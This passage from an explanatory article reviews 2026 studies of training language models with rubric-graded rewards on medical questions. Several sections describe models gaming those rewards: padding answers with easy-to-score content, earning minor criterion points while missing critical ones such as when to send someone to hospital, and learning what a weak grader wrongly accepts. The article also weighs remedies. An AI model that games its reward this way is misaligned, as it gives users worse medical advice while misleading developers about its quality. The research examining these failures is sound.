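All the judges in this study were language models, and the instructions for judging without a rubric told them to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A judge with different instructions might have penalized length less. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once, and they call the link with the criteria a correlation. The evidence would be stronger if doctors compared answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

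Training on rubric scores doesn't always make answers longer. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), another study that trained models on HealthBench, one model's answers averaged between 1,157 and 1,700 characters under every training method, and length barely correlated with score.

### When the best answers score alike

As a model improves, its answers to the same question start to meet the same criteria. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Nearly equal rewards can be worse, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges small differences.

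Suppose that early in training, real differences in quality give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.20, and the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors then account for 0.05² ÷ (0.20² + 0.05²), or 6%, of the variance in rewards. If the standard deviation from real differences later shrinks to 0.03, the errors account for 74% of the variance, even though the advantages are as large as before.

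Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Rubric System* that scoring answers one at a time limits how finely a grader can distinguish between them. They link this limit to training runs that stall or collapse, and cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who instead rank answers in a knockout tournament.

RubricHub makes the criteria harder before training begins. A language model analyzes two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For a question about paracetamol, it might supplement "gives the daily limit" with "warns that cold remedies can also contain paracetamol". Even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6 on the resulting rubrics, which leaves room to improve. When Li and colleagues rewrote the criteria for the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This tests their whole method,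 so the harder criteria may explain only part of the gain. The added criteria may also make answers worse, because most of them require more content, and Mahmoud and colleagues were using RubricHub's criteria when they found that answers became longer and less accurate.

### What might help

The best-supported remedy is a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. They also propose a way to tell when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without it. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the grader's own reward was still rising. The method can keep a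 developer from training too long on a poor grader, but it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric.

Other remedies change how the criteria enter the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric rewards on unfamiliar questions rise and then decay as training continues. Its method leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so the model never optimizes the same rubric twice, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it. This should make it harder for the model to exploit any one faulty criterion, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair the rubric's faults before training.

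*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looks at how points from easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. If it is hard to learn when to send someone to hospital but easy to add a polite closing and a reminder to drink water, a model will learn to earn the easy points first. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them are met would prevent this, but Lv and colleagues' result with hard gating suggests that strict rules can also remove deserved credit.

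Developers can also update the criteria during training, as the model finds new ways to raise its score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose this as a next step but haven't tested it. DR-Tulu-8B, a model trained with evolving rubrics, scored 50.2 on HealthBench in Li and colleagues' comparison. Without a score for an otherwise identical model trained on fixed criteria, we can't tell whether updating them helped.

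Jia and colleagues replace separate scores with a comparison on each criterion. Their system, OpenRS, first lists how two answers differ, then writes criteria for those differences under a general set of principles. The grader gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better), and the software calculates

preference = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

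If one paracetamol reply is slightly clearer than another about the interval (weight 5, verdict +1), much better about the daily limit (weight 3, verdict +2) and slightly worse about other relief (weight 2, verdict −1), its preference score is (5 + 6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.9. Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons. OpenRS instead compares the other answers with one reference answer from the group, which takes 15. Programs separately check requirements such as length or format.

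Comparing two answers on each criterion could separate good answers that meet all the same fixed criteria. It could also help the grader notice a wrong dose if the other answer gives a different one, although the grader would still have to know which is right. Jia and colleagues report that OpenRS had the best results on four tests of choosing between answers, and that using it in training instead of a conventional reward model produced steady gains. A conventional reward model gives a single score without explicit criteria, so those gains don't show that comparing answers on each criterion is better than scoring each answer separately with a rubric.

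### Why a higher HealthBench score may mislead

Many of these studies train and test with the same kind of criteria, and some use the same grader for both. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, GPT-4.1 provides the reward and grades the test, so that the reinforcement learning baseline is not at a disadvantage. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both. This overlap is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it makes higher scores weak evidence that the answers have improved. Scores on new questions can show that the model hasn't memorized particular answers, but not whether it has learned what the grader wrongly accepts or what the doctors' criteria tend to leave out.

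Testing a model with a different grader and rubrics from those used in training helps only partly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on RubricHub criteria, and GPT-4.1 then graded it using HealthBench's doctor-written criteria. Its score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Both sets of criteria mostly reward content, so a model that learns to include more can score higher on both.

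A test with an answer key is a better check. Li and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B on science criteria. They tested it on ResearchQA, which uses rubrics, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Test | Graded by | Qwen's official chat version | After rubric training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | rubric | 46.7 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| ResearchQA | rubric | 65.9 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
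| GPQA-Diamond | answer key | 51.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

The gain of 7.4 points on GPQA-Diamond suggests that some of the improvement is real, since extra content can't raise the score on a multiple-choice question. But the gains on the two rubric tests are about three times as large, and the small model beats GPT-5 on those two but not on GPQA-Diamond. Writing a full answer is a different skill from picking the right option, so the gains needn't match. RubricHub also drew some of its training questions from ResearchQA, so the score of 86.2 on that test is the least surprising in the table.
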